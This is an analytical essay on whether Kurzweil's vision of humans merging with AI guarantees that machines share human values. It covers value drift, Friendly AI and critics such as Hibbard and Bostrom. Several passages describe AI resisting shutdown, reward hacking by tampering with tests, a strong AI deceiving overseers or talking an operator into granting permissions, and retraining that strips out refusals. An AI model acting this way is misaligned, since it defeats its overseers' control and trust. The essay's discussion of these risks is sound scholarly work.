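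Someone whose brain implant gave her a new desire might not notice that it came from the device. Kurzweil describes an experiment in which researchers stimulated points in people's brains to produce particular emotions, and the subjects immediately came up with reasons for feeling them. In patients whose brain halves are no longer connected, the more verbal left half invents elaborate explanations for what the other half does, "as if the left side were the public-relations agent." Kurzweil uses these cases to show how poorly we understand our own decisions, but they also suggest that a person with an implant might explain the new desire as her own and sincerely report that the device does exactly what she wants. Her report would therefore be weak evidence that the values came from her.

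Kurzweil doesn't claim that every synthetic neocortex would get its goals from a human owner. He says that a digital brain "needs a purpose", and someone has to choose one. Watson, the IBM computer that beat two *Jeopardy!* champions in 2011, had the purpose of answering quiz questions. Kurzweil suggests a more ambitious goal, such as contributing to a better world, and immediately asks whether it should be better for biological humans or for all conscious beings.

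He also says we will need to consider the machines' moral education, and that the golden rule would be a good place to start. The rule works fairly well among people because they want similar things. A machine that didn't mind being switched off or having its memory rewritten could follow the rule and still do us great harm.

### Learning from human writing

The remaining way for human values to reach a machine is a moral education, which would draw on human culture. In the 1999 book's chapter on 2029, computers have read all available literature and multimedia, and they learn on their own. In the 2013 article, Kurzweil outlines a curriculum for networks that already recognize speech, printed characters and the structures of language. The networks would read the same documents repeatedly, gaining about one level of ideas each time, as people understand a book better when they reread it.

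Kurzweil wanted machines to read mainly to gain knowledge. But writing also records what people admire, forgive and punish, so a machine that could read well would learn a good deal about human values.

This idea comes closer to what happened than his other ideas about how machines would become intelligent. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models. To make one, developers start with an artificial neural network whose connections have random strengths, and feed it an enormous amount of text. The network predicts the next word or piece of a word, and a program compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the connections to make the right word slightly more likely. After many adjustments, the network can continue almost any passage plausibly. Suppose a character in a novel learns that her brother has stolen from their mother. A network that has picked up the patterns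 of loyalty, shame and anger in human writing will predict her reply better than one that hasn't.

Brain scanning contributed very little to this. The artificial neuron goes back to a simplified model that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published in 1943, but developers train the networks by backpropagation, which passes corrections backward from the output. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that this is not a feasible account of how brains learn, because mammalian brains do not appear to have the backward connections it needs, though he accepted that it worked well in computers.

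A network that has only learned to continue text has no settled character. It will continue a sermon or a threat, depending on which one the user starts. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers. Then people, or other models working from written principles, compare its answers, and developers adjust it toward the preferred ones, taking into account what customers will accept. Many newer systems are also trained on tasks with checkable results, such as writing a program that has to pass a test. Much of what users see as the model's values comes from these later stages.

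In his 1999 book, Kurzweil explains that the machine intelligence of 2029 has not shown people a threatening "face" because it was "initially designed to be subservient to human control." This explanation depends on what designers do, and it would be equally reassuring if nobody merged with machines.

In a conceptual essay, Heylighen gives Kurzweil some support. He argues that language models absorb human values together with human knowledge, because the patterns of human text contain both. He also thinks an intelligent system needs values to cope with the frame problem, which is that there are too many possible actions and consequences for any computer to search. Someone planning a wedding, for example, doesn't work out every consequence of each seating arrangement, because she has a sense of what matters at weddings. Heylighen concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language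 models, since their intelligence depends on values they learned from people.

If Heylighen is right, reading can pass on values that nobody could have written down as rules, which is one of the great advantages of copying a brain. But having a sense of what matters to people is different from wanting things to go well for them. A con man who preys on lonely widows understands very well what matters to them. Heylighen's argument shows at most that a capable model must represent human values somehow, while the merger argument works only if the model acts on them.

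In a scene from the 1999 book, set in 2019, Molly judges a Turing test and recognizes that Sheila is a computer from the way it talks about being angry with its daughter. "She just wasn't sympathetic enough," Molly says. A language model trained on countless accounts of family quarrels would have a much better chance of fooling Molly, but its ability to talk like a loving mother would not show her how it would treat a child.

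The other half of Heylighen's argument counts against Kurzweil, although Heylighen offers it as reassurance. He argues that values arise because living things must keep rebuilding themselves or die. Evolution has given them internal signals that steer them away from danger, so an animal spits out a bitter berry before the poison can kill it. A language model doesn't have to maintain itself in this way. It produces text for people and takes its goals from their prompts, so in Heylighen's view it has no drive to survive or dominate, and it can't suffer.

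On that account, a language model knows a great deal about human caring but doesn't care about anyone, which makes it more like a library than a descendant. It also serves whoever is using it, including people who are cruel. Heylighen himself concludes that the real difficulty is making sure the models apply the ethical values they have learned, which someone still has to do.

His reassurance is also open to doubt. The usual argument that a machine would resist being switched off assumes only that it has a goal, such as a week-long job from a user, not that it has an evolved fear of death. Heylighen answers that no machine could compute a complete utility function (a score for every possible outcome) for a realistic goal, and he thinks this rules out the argument that very different goals lead to the same intermediate aims. But people can't compute such a function either, and more money is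 still useful to most of them, whatever their goals.

Researchers can test whether the values a model picks up are stable. They can put the same dilemma to it in different words and languages, give it tasks in which acting decently takes longer, and check whether its choices change after further training on something unrelated. There is already some reason to doubt that the values are stable. When a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), other people can retrain it, and some do so to remove its refusals. The retrained model may then help a stalker whom the original would have refused, even though both were trained on the same books.

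Training by reward can also teach habits that nobody intended. Heylighen describes reward hacking, in which a system finds a loophole that earns the reward without achieving its purpose. He compares this to a related problem in schools, where teachers prepare pupils for the exam and neglect their understanding. A model that practices writing programs might learn to pass by tampering with the test. The reward would then teach it to cheat, even though it may have read many essays praising honesty.

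Kurzweil's curriculum carries another risk because he also wants a module that constantly checks the machine's ideas against one another and resolves contradictions, either by rejecting one idea or by finding a higher-level idea that explains both. This would improve the machine's factual beliefs. But many people believe both that wrongdoers should get what they deserve and that mercy is good, and Kurzweil wrote in his 2005 book that we thrive on holding contradictory views. A machine that removed such contradictions might end up with a more consistent morality that few people would accept.

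### The route the argument needs

The merger argument works only if machines act on human motives, because a machine that only knows about human values may not act on them. A faithful copy of a decent person's brain would have human motives. An implant would not need its own, as long as its wearer's brain kept setting its goals. These two cases make Kurzweil's claim that AI "will be us" sound plausible.

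So far developers have instead trained machines on human writing and then shaped their behavior with examples and rewards. Human values do influence the result, but developers still have to decide how the machine should behave and check that it does, which is the job the merger was supposed to make unnecessary. Connecting the machines to people's brains later would not remove that job. If the woman with the cloud neocortex gets her extension, the system at the other end may well be a descendant of today's language models. Training would have shaped its behavior before she connected to it.

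## What the books say about the danger of AI

If merging with machines does not guarantee that they will share human goals, someone has to plan for machines that don't. Kurzweil accepts this, and in his 2005 book he calls "unfriendly" AI a more compelling threat to human survival than engineered viruses or runaway nanobots. Yet he works out the nanobot danger in detail and gives the AI danger only a few paragraphs, where he mainly reassures readers that the AI will be us.

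### The 1999 book and Joy's alarm

Kurzweil deliberately left the dangers of technology out of his first book. In the mid-1980s he already feared that a skilled person with ordinary laboratory equipment could turn a common microbe into a new disease, and he didn't want to hear on the radio that a killer had got the idea from him. Critics then complained that he had covered only the benefits of technology, so in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* he tried to cover the dangers too.

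The danger Kurzweil describes most fully in chapter 7 is nanobots. He writes that they are useful only in the trillions, and that the only affordable way to get trillions is to have them build copies of themselves. If a software error kept them from stopping, they could go on consuming anything that contains carbon, including every living thing. He thinks engineers can make such an accident unlikely, since they already write very reliable software for autopilots and life-support systems, but he admits that this is "not entirely convincing." He worries more about deliberate use. An attacker could program nanobots to multiply only inside an enemy's territory, and so could release them without being suicidal.

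In Chapter 8, Kurzweil quotes a long warning about intelligent machines and names its author, Theodore Kaczynski, only at the end. Kaczynski, the American known as the Unabomber, killed three people with homemade bombs in a campaign against modern technology.

Kaczynski supposes that machines can do everything better than people can. If people let the machines decide things, he thinks they will hand over more and more decisions because the machines make better ones, even if the machines never rebel. Eventually society will be too complicated for people to run without the machines, and turning them off would amount to suicide. If people keep control instead, it will belong to a small elite that no longer needs anyone else's work. That elite might exterminate everyone else if it is ruthless, or look after them like domestic animals if it is kind.

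Kurzweil's reply is mostly about jobs. He argues that automation has created more and better work than it has destroyed, and points out that about a third of Americans had jobs in 1870 and about two thirds in 1998. But the new jobs keep requiring more skill, and he expects that they will eventually require more than any unaided person can learn, so people will be able to keep pace only by merging with their technology. Merging helps with the fear that people will become useless. It helps much less with the fear that they will lose control, because a manager who gets an implant to follow the machines' decisions then depends on machines to understand the decisions as well as to make them.

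In the dialogue that closes the chapter, Kurzweil grants that society already depends on computers in the way Kaczynski describes, and says the machines just aren't intelligent enough yet. Molly asks whether we are risking the survival of the human race for a spiritual quest. "Yeah, basically," he answers. He thinks the potential gains are worth the risk but says he can't easily demonstrate this belief.

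By 2099, in the book's story, nanobots have caused several serious incidents, and the security agencies mainly worry about hostile software. Molly has heard that virus scans use more than half of the computing on the Web. She says that her contemporaries respect the few people who still think with their original brains, and adds that "we're required to", because a law protects them. The lawmakers presumably include minds far more powerful than the people the law protects, and Kurzweil doesn't explain what would stop them from repealing it.

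In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) writes that the Kaczynski passage troubled him more than anything else in the manuscript Kurzweil had given him. One of Kaczynski's bombs had gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist, and Joy found it hard to admit that he saw some merit in the reasoning. He began showing the passage to friends and watching how they reacted when they learned who had written it.

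Joy's own argument is mainly about things that copy themselves. A bomb explodes once, but an engineered microbe, a nanobot or a robot that builds robots can multiply. Nuclear weapons also required rare materials and closely guarded information. Joy thought knowledge alone might be enough to misuse the new technologies, so a small group could do damage that once only a government could do.

His discussion of robots relies on Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University. Moravec compared humans with the marsupials of South America, which had the continent largely to themselves until the isthmus of Panama rose. Northern mammals with slightly more effective bodies then crossed over and replaced nearly all of them within a few thousand years. Moravec expected that robot industries in a completely free market would compete for matter, energy and space until humans could no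 longer afford to live, although governments might delay this for a long time by taxing the robots' output.

Joy asked the computer designer Danny Hillis about Kurzweil's idea that humans will merge with machines, and Hillis said that the changes would come gradually and that we would get used to them. This didn't reassure Joy, who doubted that downloaded people would still be human. After a career spent trying to make software reliable, he also thought that people tend to overestimate their ability to design things. He proposed "relinquishment", or limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies, modeled on the United States' decision to give up biological weapons. According to Joy, Kurzweil gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through," which Joy did not find encouraging.

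Kurzweil answers Joy in chapter 8 of the 2005 book, and the two men disagree less than their reputations suggest. Kurzweil says people invite him to debates to defend technology's promise, but he often spends most of his time defending Joy's view that the dangers are real. Joy told him he had never meant to abandon whole fields of research. Both opposed publishing the genomes of dangerous microbes, and Hibbard mentions their October 2005 newspaper article against releasing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus.

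They differ on how much to give up. Kurzweil argues that only a totalitarian government could enforce a ban on a field like nanotechnology. He says a ban would also drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would do it while responsible scientists lost the tools they needed to develop defenses. He accepts narrower limits, such as a rule against building nanobots that can reproduce in the natural environment.

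### The nanobot calculation

Under the heading "... and Dangers", Kurzweil estimates how quickly runaway nanobots could destroy all life on Earth. He puts the number of carbon atoms in living things at about 10<sup>45</sup> and the number in one nanobot at about 10<sup>6</sup>, so that carbon could make about 10<sup>39</sup> nanobots. A single self-copying nanobot would reach that number after 130 doublings, since 2<sup>130</sup> is about 1.4 × 10<sup>39</sup>. The nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas had estimated that each doubling would take at least 100 seconds. At that rate, 130 doublings would take 13,000 seconds, or about three and a half hours.

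Kurzweil notes that the result depends little on the exact figures. If each nanobot contained a thousand times less carbon than he assumed, the process would need only ten more doublings, or about 17 minutes. Distance matters more, because nanobots are too small to travel quickly. He says destruction spreading outward from one point would probably take weeks to circle the globe, and people would notice it.

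He then imagines an attacker who avoids this problem in two stages. For several weeks the nanobots spread quietly around the world, using only one carbon atom in every 10<sup>15</sup>, which makes them very hard to detect. Then each one multiplies where it is. It needs about 50 doublings to consume its share, so the destruction takes about ninety minutes.

Kurzweil then describes defenses against the attack. One is the "broadcast architecture", in which a nanobot doesn't carry the instructions for copying itself and has to request them each time from a secure central server. He says an attacker could get around this by altering the nanobots to keep the instructions and pass them on. Another defense is an immune system of nanobots that patrols the environment and destroys harmful ones. In the dialogue at the end of the chapter, the character Charles Darwin points out that these defensive nanobots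 would already be spread through the living world, as the first stage of the attack requires, so a hacker would only have to switch on their copying. Ray agrees that they will have to be careful about that.

Kurzweil considers variants in which nanobots live on carbon dissolved in the sea, on airborne dust or on rocks. He describes no comparable scenario for AI in these pages, an omission Hibbard calls "puzzling". Kurzweil could have followed the same pattern for AI by describing what goal the machine had and how it came to have it, how it might gain power, how long people would have to notice, and what they could still do by then.

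### Each technology as a defense against the last

Kurzweil describes three revolutions, in genetics, nanotechnology and AI, and expects each to protect us from the dangers of the one before. He predicts that nanobots able to destroy any virus will end the danger from engineered viruses in the 2020s. In his view, nanobots will then be a greater danger, because they'll be thousands of times stronger, faster and more intelligent than living things, but strong AI will eventually protect us from them. He expects unfriendly AI to be the more compelling danger after that, and he proposes no fourth technology to protect us from it.

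In the chapter's final dialogue, Molly asks about strong AI, and Ray says the good news is that it will be smart enough to keep our defenses ahead of hostile nanotechnology. "Assuming it's on our side," says Ned Ludd, the legendary machine-breaker. The chapter ends with Ray's reply, "Indeed."

Kurzweil classes unfriendly AI as an existential risk, a term he takes from Nick Bostrom for dangers that could destroy humanity or permanently cripple it. He also considers stranger risks, including the possibility that we live in a computer simulation whose owners might switch it off. To avoid that, he advises us to stay interesting to whoever is watching. His discussion of the simulation is several times as long as his paragraph headed "Strong AI".

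Kurzweil writes that after engineered viruses and self-replicating nanobots, we will meet robots more intelligent than we are, and he asks "who's to say" that they will stay reliably friendly "to mere biological humans?" He starts his answer by noting in parentheses that he counts nonbiological intelligence as still human. He then says that the dangers are profound because AI amplifies intelligence, and that intelligence is "inherently impossible to control". The broadcast architecture, which requires nanobots to get permission from a central server to replicate, works because a nanobot isn't clever enough to get around it. A strong AI that needed such permission might find a flaw in the server's software or talk the operator into granting it.

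Kurzweil's question and his parenthesis don't fit together well. If the robots count as human, he is asking whether one kind of human will be friendly to another, and the historical evidence on that is mixed. The phrase "mere biological humans" separates the two groups and suggests that one will look down on the other. Some pages later he repeats the reassurance that strong AI will reflect our values because it will be us. But he also calls unfriendly AI an existential risk, which he would have no reason to do if he were sure of this.

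A defender could reconcile the two claims by saying that most AI will be part of us and that the danger comes from rare exceptions. Kurzweil does call the AI he fears "pathological", which suggests he sees it as an exception. But his own nanobot calculation starts from a single defective machine. If one pathological AI could copy and improve itself in a similar way, having other, well-behaved machines would help much less, unless they could stop it in time.

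Merging also creates a new danger, which Kurzweil calls serious though not existential. Someone could put undetectable nanobots into a city's water and use them to monitor or even control people's thoughts. Hackers could also tamper with nanobots that people had chosen to install.

### Friendly AI and the program for defense

Near the end of chapter 8, Kurzweil discusses protection from unfriendly AI and describes the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher who coined the term "friendly AI". According to Kurzweil, Yudkowsky studied designs and ethical rules that might keep a strong AI friendly to biological humanity, and supportive of its values, once it can change its own program. Such a machine might start out friendly but alter its goals by accident while improving its reasoning, and the altered version would then write the next one.

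Kurzweil quotes Yudkowsky's conclusion that we need to "get it right the first time", because no one can recall an AI that is improving itself. The initial design must have "zero nonrecoverable errors", which still leaves room for ordinary mistakes. If the AI gave bad legal advice, its makers could correct it, as long as it let them. But if the mistake was in whatever made it accept correction, they could no longer repair it.

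Kurzweil calls proposals for friendly AI useful for discussion, but says that strategies to "absolutely ensure" that future AI has human ethics and values are not yet feasible. That was true in 2005. But he doesn't hold nanotechnology to the same standard. He finds a way around nearly every safeguard against hostile nanobots, and compares the encryption of their copying instructions to the protections on music files, which people have easily broken. He still concludes that protection is possible, because each safeguard works up to a certain level of sophistication, and he wants society to give its highest priority to keeping defenses ahead of attacks. He could likewise have treated the flaws in the proposals for friendly AI as a reason to work harder on them.

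Kurzweil is also inconsistent about learning from mistakes. He takes comfort from the history of computer viruses, which programmers have controlled by responding to each new one as it appeared. But in the same chapter he says we can't rely on trial and error against existential risks, and Yudkowsky's warning implies that a self-improving AI may allow only one trial. Even so, Kurzweil recommends incremental progress in an open market as the way to give technology humane values.

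His "Program for GNR Defense" mostly concerns microbes and nanobots. He wants the government to spend tens of billions of dollars a year on defensive technologies, starting with antiviral drugs, and to approve new treatments faster. He proposes randomly testing blood samples around the world for unknown microbes, which could give early warning of an epidemic. He supports short, well-defined moratoriums like the one geneticists observed in 1975. He also expects that governments will sometimes have a legitimate need to monitor the software running in people's brains, but acknowledges that they could easily abuse this power.

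None of this, he says, will be adequate against strong AI. He says research on AI defenses deserves support, and more of it as strong AI gets closer, but he doesn't describe any such defense. He writes that "there is no purely technical strategy that is workable in this area", because a greater intelligence will always find a way around measures devised by a lesser one. He therefore recommends that we foster tolerance, liberty and our other good values in society, in the hope that the machines will come to share them.

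### Hibbard's objection

Hibbard rejects Kurzweil's reason for ruling out technical strategies, which is that a greater intelligence will get around our safeguards. He answers that it will not do so if we design it "to not want to circumvent protective measures." Similarly, a grandfather playing with small children could easily leave the jail they have built from sofa cushions, but he stays because he wants the game to go on. Kurzweil's argument shows only that safeguards would fail against an intelligence that wanted to get around them.

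This objection applies especially well to Kurzweil's argument because he had just described Friendly AI, an example of what Hibbard recommends. Friendly AI is an attempt to set a machine's goals, and it doesn't depend on confining the machine. Kurzweil may have meant only that nobody could guarantee the result, but then he should have called the technical strategy uncertain, which is also how he describes his own.

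Designing what a machine wants is still very difficult. A grandfather playing a game in which he must stay on the cushions will leave them if he smells smoke, because he cares about other things more than the game. A machine with an important job might likewise respect its safeguards only until they got in the way. Its designers would have to make sure it valued the safeguards above every other goal, even in situations they hadn't thought of. They would also have trouble checking that they had succeeded, since a machine that wanted to escape and knew they were watching would have a good reason to seem content.

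Hibbard also expects some people to build machines that ignore the rules. He proposes developing law-abiding AIs to help find and eliminate those machines, and notes that this resembles Kurzweil's plan to answer dangerous technology with defensive technology. Hibbard's plan works only if the law-abiding machines stay ahead, and a hacker might turn them against us, as Darwin suggested for the defensive nanobots. Hibbard doesn't claim it would be easy. He points out that Kurzweil considers defenses against nanobots very difficult but still insists on developing them to avoid a catastrophe, and he argues that the same reasoning applies to AI.

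Kurzweil's alternative, improving social values, faces the same difficulty. Even if people become more tolerant over the next twenty years, a machine will acquire their tolerance only if someone copies it from a brain, trains it in with examples or chooses a goal that includes it. Each of these is a technical step that can go wrong in a tolerant society. If no technical strategy can shape a strong AI's goals, better social values can't shape them either.

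### Kurzweil's statements after 2005

Kurzweil returned to the subject in December 2014, after the physicist Stephen Hawking warned that AI could end the human race. In an essay for *Time* titled "Don't Fear Artificial Intelligence", he argued that films show a few people fighting over a single AI, whereas a billion people or more already had real AI. He pointed to biologists' success with safety guidelines since the 1970s and concluded that the most important way to keep AI safe was to improve human government and social institutions. He had proposed the same strategy in 2005. Wide distribution would make it harder for one person to monopolize AI, but it wouldn't correct a fault in the machines' goals, because if a billion people used copies of the same system, every copy would have that fault.

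In 2017 Kurzweil helped draw up the Asilomar AI Principles, voluntary guidelines from a California conference of AI researchers and others. Under one principle, developers should design highly autonomous systems so that their goals and behavior stay in line with human values for as long as they operate. By supporting it, he endorsed an aim close to Yudkowsky's, though the principle includes no method for achieving it.

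In the chapter on peril in his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil treats alignment, or making an AI's goals match what people intend, as a technical research problem. He divides the dangers of superintelligent AI into misuse, outer misalignment and inner misalignment. In misuse, the AI does what its operators want, but they want to do harm, for example by designing a deadly virus. In outer misalignment, the programmers give the AI a goal that doesn't match what they intend, like King Midas's wish that everything he touched would turn to gold. In inner misalignment, the AI learns to pursue its goal, even a well-chosen one, in a way that leads to bad behavior in at least some situations.

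Kurzweil also describes methods that researchers have proposed. In one, two AIs debate a question too complicated for people to judge unaided, and each points out flaws in the other's argument so that a human can decide between them. In another, called iterated amplification, people use a weak AI to help them build a stronger one with the right goals, then use that one to help build the next. He thinks alignment will be very hard, but that AI will help us solve it. In this book he therefore drops the claim that no technical strategy is workable, and comes close to Hibbard's position that we should work on the machines' goals.

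Kurzweil has kept other parts of the 2005 argument. He still thinks that an AI smarter than its makers might get around any precaution, that no general strategy can rule this out, and that better institutions are the most important safeguard. He also repeats, in a book subtitled *When We Merge with AI*, that AI will reflect our values because it will be us, though he now adds that this is true in an important sense. He doesn't explain how this claim relates to the research he has just described. If merging were enough to make AI safe, inner and outer misalignment would be minor worries, yet he presents them as serious ones.

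His interviews that year were more relaxed. *PCMag* ran one under the headline "AI Is Not Going to Kill You, But Ignoring It Might". He told *The Observer* that we have to monitor what AI is doing, but simply opposing it makes no sense because the advantages are so great. He also said that major companies were putting more effort into making their systems safe and aligned with human values than into new advances. He gave no figures for this claim, which is about engineers' work rather than who counts as human.

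Iterated amplification also needs a trustworthy starting point. Someone has to check that the first weak AI has the right goals before it helps build a stronger one. A missed flaw could pass from one machine to the next and become harder to find as the machines surpass the people checking them. A brain implant that made a person cleverer might make her better at this checking, but she would first have to work out, without its help, whether the implant was trustworthy.

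## Whether human values would survive the merger

Even if everyone's implants pass that check, the merger happens on Kurzweil's dates, and each person enters it with ordinary human values, the merger argument works only if those values last for decades afterwards, while people repeatedly rebuild their own minds. Researchers call a change in what an agent ultimately wants "value drift". Merged minds would be more susceptible to it than ours are, because they could alter the parts of themselves that determine what they want.

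### The same person with other values

Kurzweil argues that we would survive the merger because it would be gradual. He describes his own pattern as changing "slowly and in a continuum", so there is no moment when a new Ray replaces the old one. This supports the claim that he remains the same person, but it doesn't show that his values would survive. Many small changes can add up to a large one, just as someone who turns one degree left at every step faces the opposite direction after 180 steps.

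Value drift could produce the reverse of Ray 2. The man would still be Ray, with an unbroken history to prove it, but he would no longer care about what Ray cared about.

In the dialogues of the 2005 book, Molly appears both as a woman of 2004 and as her future self. The Molly of 2104 says that she can change who she is "quite readily" because she is nonbiological, and that when she is in the mood she combines her thoughts with someone else's to make a merged identity. At the end of chapter 3, the Molly of 2004 suggests that her future self and George, a machine intelligence, may both be missing something they aren't aware of. George can't see how that is possible, and the future Molly answers, "Definitely not."

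A woman who has merged with a machine is badly placed to know whether her values survived. If she forgets a phone number, she finds out when she needs to call it, but if she stops caring about something, nothing reminds her, because caring about it was what made her think of it.

A person's values could drift without anyone tampering with them. A woman who thought a million times faster than she used to, at the speed of Kurzweil's circuits, would wait the equivalent of eleven and a half days whenever her elderly father paused for one second to find a word. She may love him as much as ever on the first visit, and she could slow herself down for his sake, but she would keep doing so only as long as she still wanted to.

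### What small losses add up to

Small changes to a person's values could add up over many upgrades. Suppose that each upgrade to someone's mind keeps 99% of her values and loses the rest for good. This figure is only an illustration, since nobody knows how to count a person's values. She would have 98.01% of her original values after two upgrades, and 0.99<sup>*n*</sup> of them after *n* upgrades. About half would remain after 69 upgrades, 37% after 100, and 0.004% after 1,000.

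| Share of values kept at each upgrade | After 30 upgrades | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 74% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.7% | 99% | 90% |

Someone who expects to live indefinitely could plausibly go through a thousand upgrades, which would take 83 years at one a month. To keep 90% of her values over that time, she could lose only about one part in ten thousand with each upgrade. If she lost 1% each time instead, but compared herself only with the previous month's version, she would find a 99% match and see no cause for alarm.

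Values differ in importance and depend on one another, but the model treats them as equal and independent. Losing a taste for opera would matter much less than losing mercy, and a person who lost her regard for the truth might soon lose other things that depend on it. Losing a value can also do harm even if its opposite doesn't replace it. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) points out that if a powerful system is merely neutral about something we value, that is enough for us to lose it in the long run. If the system values scientific progress and has no view on human existence, we can't expect humans to survive.

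The model also assumes that losses are permanent. If a person still loses 1% of her surviving values at each upgrade but then recovers 4% of whatever is missing, the decline levels off with about 80% of her original values left. But she needs a source to recover them from, such as a stored copy of her earlier self or friends who have not changed in the same way.

People's values change over their lives, sometimes for the worse, but people die, and every newborn starts with much the same inherited capacity for affection and fear. Even a culture that has turned cruel has to raise children who cry when they see someone hurt. Minds that lived indefinitely and edited themselves would have to find another way to restore these capacities.

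### Which part would steer

The balance between the biological and machine parts of a merged mind would also shift toward the machine. Kurzweil estimates that each brain performs 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second, which gives ten billion people a combined capacity of 10<sup>26</sup>. By the mid-2040s, he expects $1,000 to buy that much computing and the world to spend about a trillion dollars a year on computers, which is a billion times $1,000. The machines built in 2045 would therefore have a billion times the capacity of all human brains together.

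A billion is about thirty doublings. If each doubling of a person's capacity counted as one upgrade in the illustration, she would keep 74% of her values, or about 21% if each doubling preserved only 95%.

The biological brain might still set the goals of a merged mind even if the machinery had most of the capacity. On Kurzweil's account, the old pleasure and fear centers already set the goals that a much larger neocortex pursues. But when Bill Gates objects in their dialogue that the awakened universe will have silicon intelligence, Kurzweil agrees that the nonbiological portion of our intelligence "will predominate".

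To steer the merged mind, the biological part would need to understand what the machinery proposes and be able to stop it. The difference in speed makes both hard. The machinery could do eleven days' worth of thinking in the second it took the neurons to react, and the neurons would then judge a summary that the machinery had prepared. The biological part might believe it was in control even if the machinery was making the decisions, so other people would have good reason to find out the machinery's goals.

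The biological part would not stay the same either. Kurzweil describes a study in which Edward Taub of the University of Alabama compared experienced string players with people who played no instrument. The brain regions that handle touch from the fingers of the left hand, which work the strings, were much larger in the musicians. The regions for the right hand did not differ. Taub said that the brain reorganizes itself even in someone who takes up the violin at 40. A brain attached to a powerful extension for twenty years would presumably adapt to it too, so a person's preferences could change even if she kept all her original neurons.

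Chalmers thinks that to match the speed and capacity of nonbiological systems in the long run, we would probably have to "dispense with our biological core entirely." Human values would then survive only if the machinery contained them.

### Protecting one's goals while changing oneself

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro gives a well-known reason to expect intelligent agents to resist drift in their values. He imagines an arsonist trying to alter an agent that loves books so that it enjoys burning them. The agent has to judge this change by its current values, so it would see becoming a book burner as a disaster and will go to great lengths to keep its goals as they are.

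In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom argues that an agent with almost any final goal has reason to preserve it, because the agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them in the future. He adds that for software minds, which could copy themselves and swap memories, keeping the same goals might matter more than keeping the same body or personality.

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Bostrom and Yudkowsky respond to Kurzweil's claim that nobody can control intelligence. Like Hibbard, they argue that a machine able to escape its makers' control need not want to become hostile. Their example is Gandhi, who did not want to kill people and so would not knowingly have taken a pill that made him want to.

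Kurzweil could apply this reply to merged humans. A woman who loved her children would refuse an upgrade that would make her indifferent to them. If people always refused such upgrades, and repaired any damage they discovered, the figures in the table would be far too pessimistic.

But Gandhi knows what the pill would do to him. The woman would buy her upgrade for a better memory or quicker judgment, and caring less about her children would be a side effect that even the engineers might not have foreseen. To refuse it, she would have to predict how it would change her values, which requires knowing what they are. Heylighen observed that people are unaware of most of the values they rely on. The woman may never have noticed, for example, how much of her kindness depended on being easily distracted from her work.

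An artificial agent may have an advantage over a person here. Chalmers notes that if engineers build a system on the principles of decision theory, it will have a utility function, which they can write directly. The system could at least copy that function exactly into its next version, whereas a person has no such function to copy. Even so, Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials*, recalls that Yudkowsky once seemed hopeful that he could work out how to make an AI keep humane values as it became superintelligent, but grew more and more impressed by how hard this would be.

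In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom observes that people often seem happy to let their values drift. Someone who decides to have a child may expect to love that child for its own sake, even though he doesn't especially like children now. Few of us would tell him to protect his present goals. So a merged person couldn't simply reject every change to her values. She would have to judge which changes to welcome and which to refuse, using a mind that earlier upgrades had already altered.

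One remedy would be to compare each new version with the original as well as with the last. She might also let an unenhanced friend veto upgrades. This would work only while the friend could understand them, which might not be long.

A person considering an upgrade might also be in a hurry. Chalmers describes a crisis in which saving the world requires creating a powerful successor immediately, with no time to get its values right. Everyday competition could create similar but milder pressure. A lawyer whose rivals had all installed an upgrade would install it too, without spending a year studying how it had affected their consciences.

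Goertzel, an AI researcher, questions the view of the mind behind these arguments. He thinks Bostrom and Yudkowsky treat an intelligent system as a reward maximizer and mistake the dangers of that design for dangers of AI in general. He prefers David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas's account of intelligence as open-ended. They describe a mind that organizes itself and develops beyond what it was as it interacts closely with a world that is also changing.

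That sounds more like a human being than like a machine with one fixed goal. It also makes the paperclip maximizer, Bostrom's machine that turns the earth into paperclips, look less typical. But the argument that agents will guard their goals applies best to agents with fixed goals. If merged people are open-ended in Goertzel's sense, they are less likely to pursue one foolish aim forever, but also less likely to keep the aims we would want them to keep.

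### The claim that evolution tends toward love

Kurzweil also gives a reason to think values would improve. In chapter 7 of the 2005 book, he writes that evolution moves toward greater complexity, knowledge, intelligence and beauty, and toward "greater levels of subtle attributes such as love." Monotheists describe God as having these qualities without limit, so he concludes that evolution moves "inexorably" toward their conception of God without ever reaching it. Since he counts technology as a continuation of evolution, future minds should, on this argument, be more loving than ours.

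Evolution produced mothers who feed and defend their young, but it also produced wasps whose larvae eat living caterpillars from within. Charles Darwin, who has a speaking part in Kurzweil's dialogues, wrote in 1860 that he could not persuade himself that a benevolent God had designed these wasps. Love and parasitism have both lasted because both can help organisms leave descendants. By this reasoning, whether future minds will be loving depends on whether loving minds do better than others in the conditions they live in, and we don't know what those conditions will be.

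The rest of Kurzweil's case depends on intelligence. He says that much human thought today is "petty and derivative", and contrasts it with Einstein working out general relativity and Beethoven imagining symphonies he would never hear. Our future selves, he writes, will be "vastly more intelligent and so will exhibit these finer qualities". That inference is reasonable if the finer qualities are insight and musical imagination, but not if they include kindness. Beethoven, for example, spent years fighting his brother's widow in court for custody of her son, and the boy later tried to kill himself.

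Elsewhere in the chapter, Kurzweil lists the ability to love as an example of emotional intelligence. Greater intelligence would then, by definition, include a greater ability to love. But people don't love everyone they are able to love, and a mind with an enormous capacity for affection might love only minds like itself.

The orthogonality thesis counts against this inference, and it applies to enhanced people as well as to machines. A person could gain intelligence without becoming kinder or crueler. A good doctor would cure more patients. A man with a grudge against his brother would be much better at revenge, and being more intelligent would not necessarily make him give up the grudge.

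Enhanced humans would still be more likely than an arbitrary machine to have human values, because they begin with human goals. Bostrom accepts this in the 2012 paper. He says we might predict a digital mind's motives from those of the human it was copied from, and it might keep some of them even after enhancement makes it superintelligent. He adds that the copying or the later enhancement could easily corrupt these motives.

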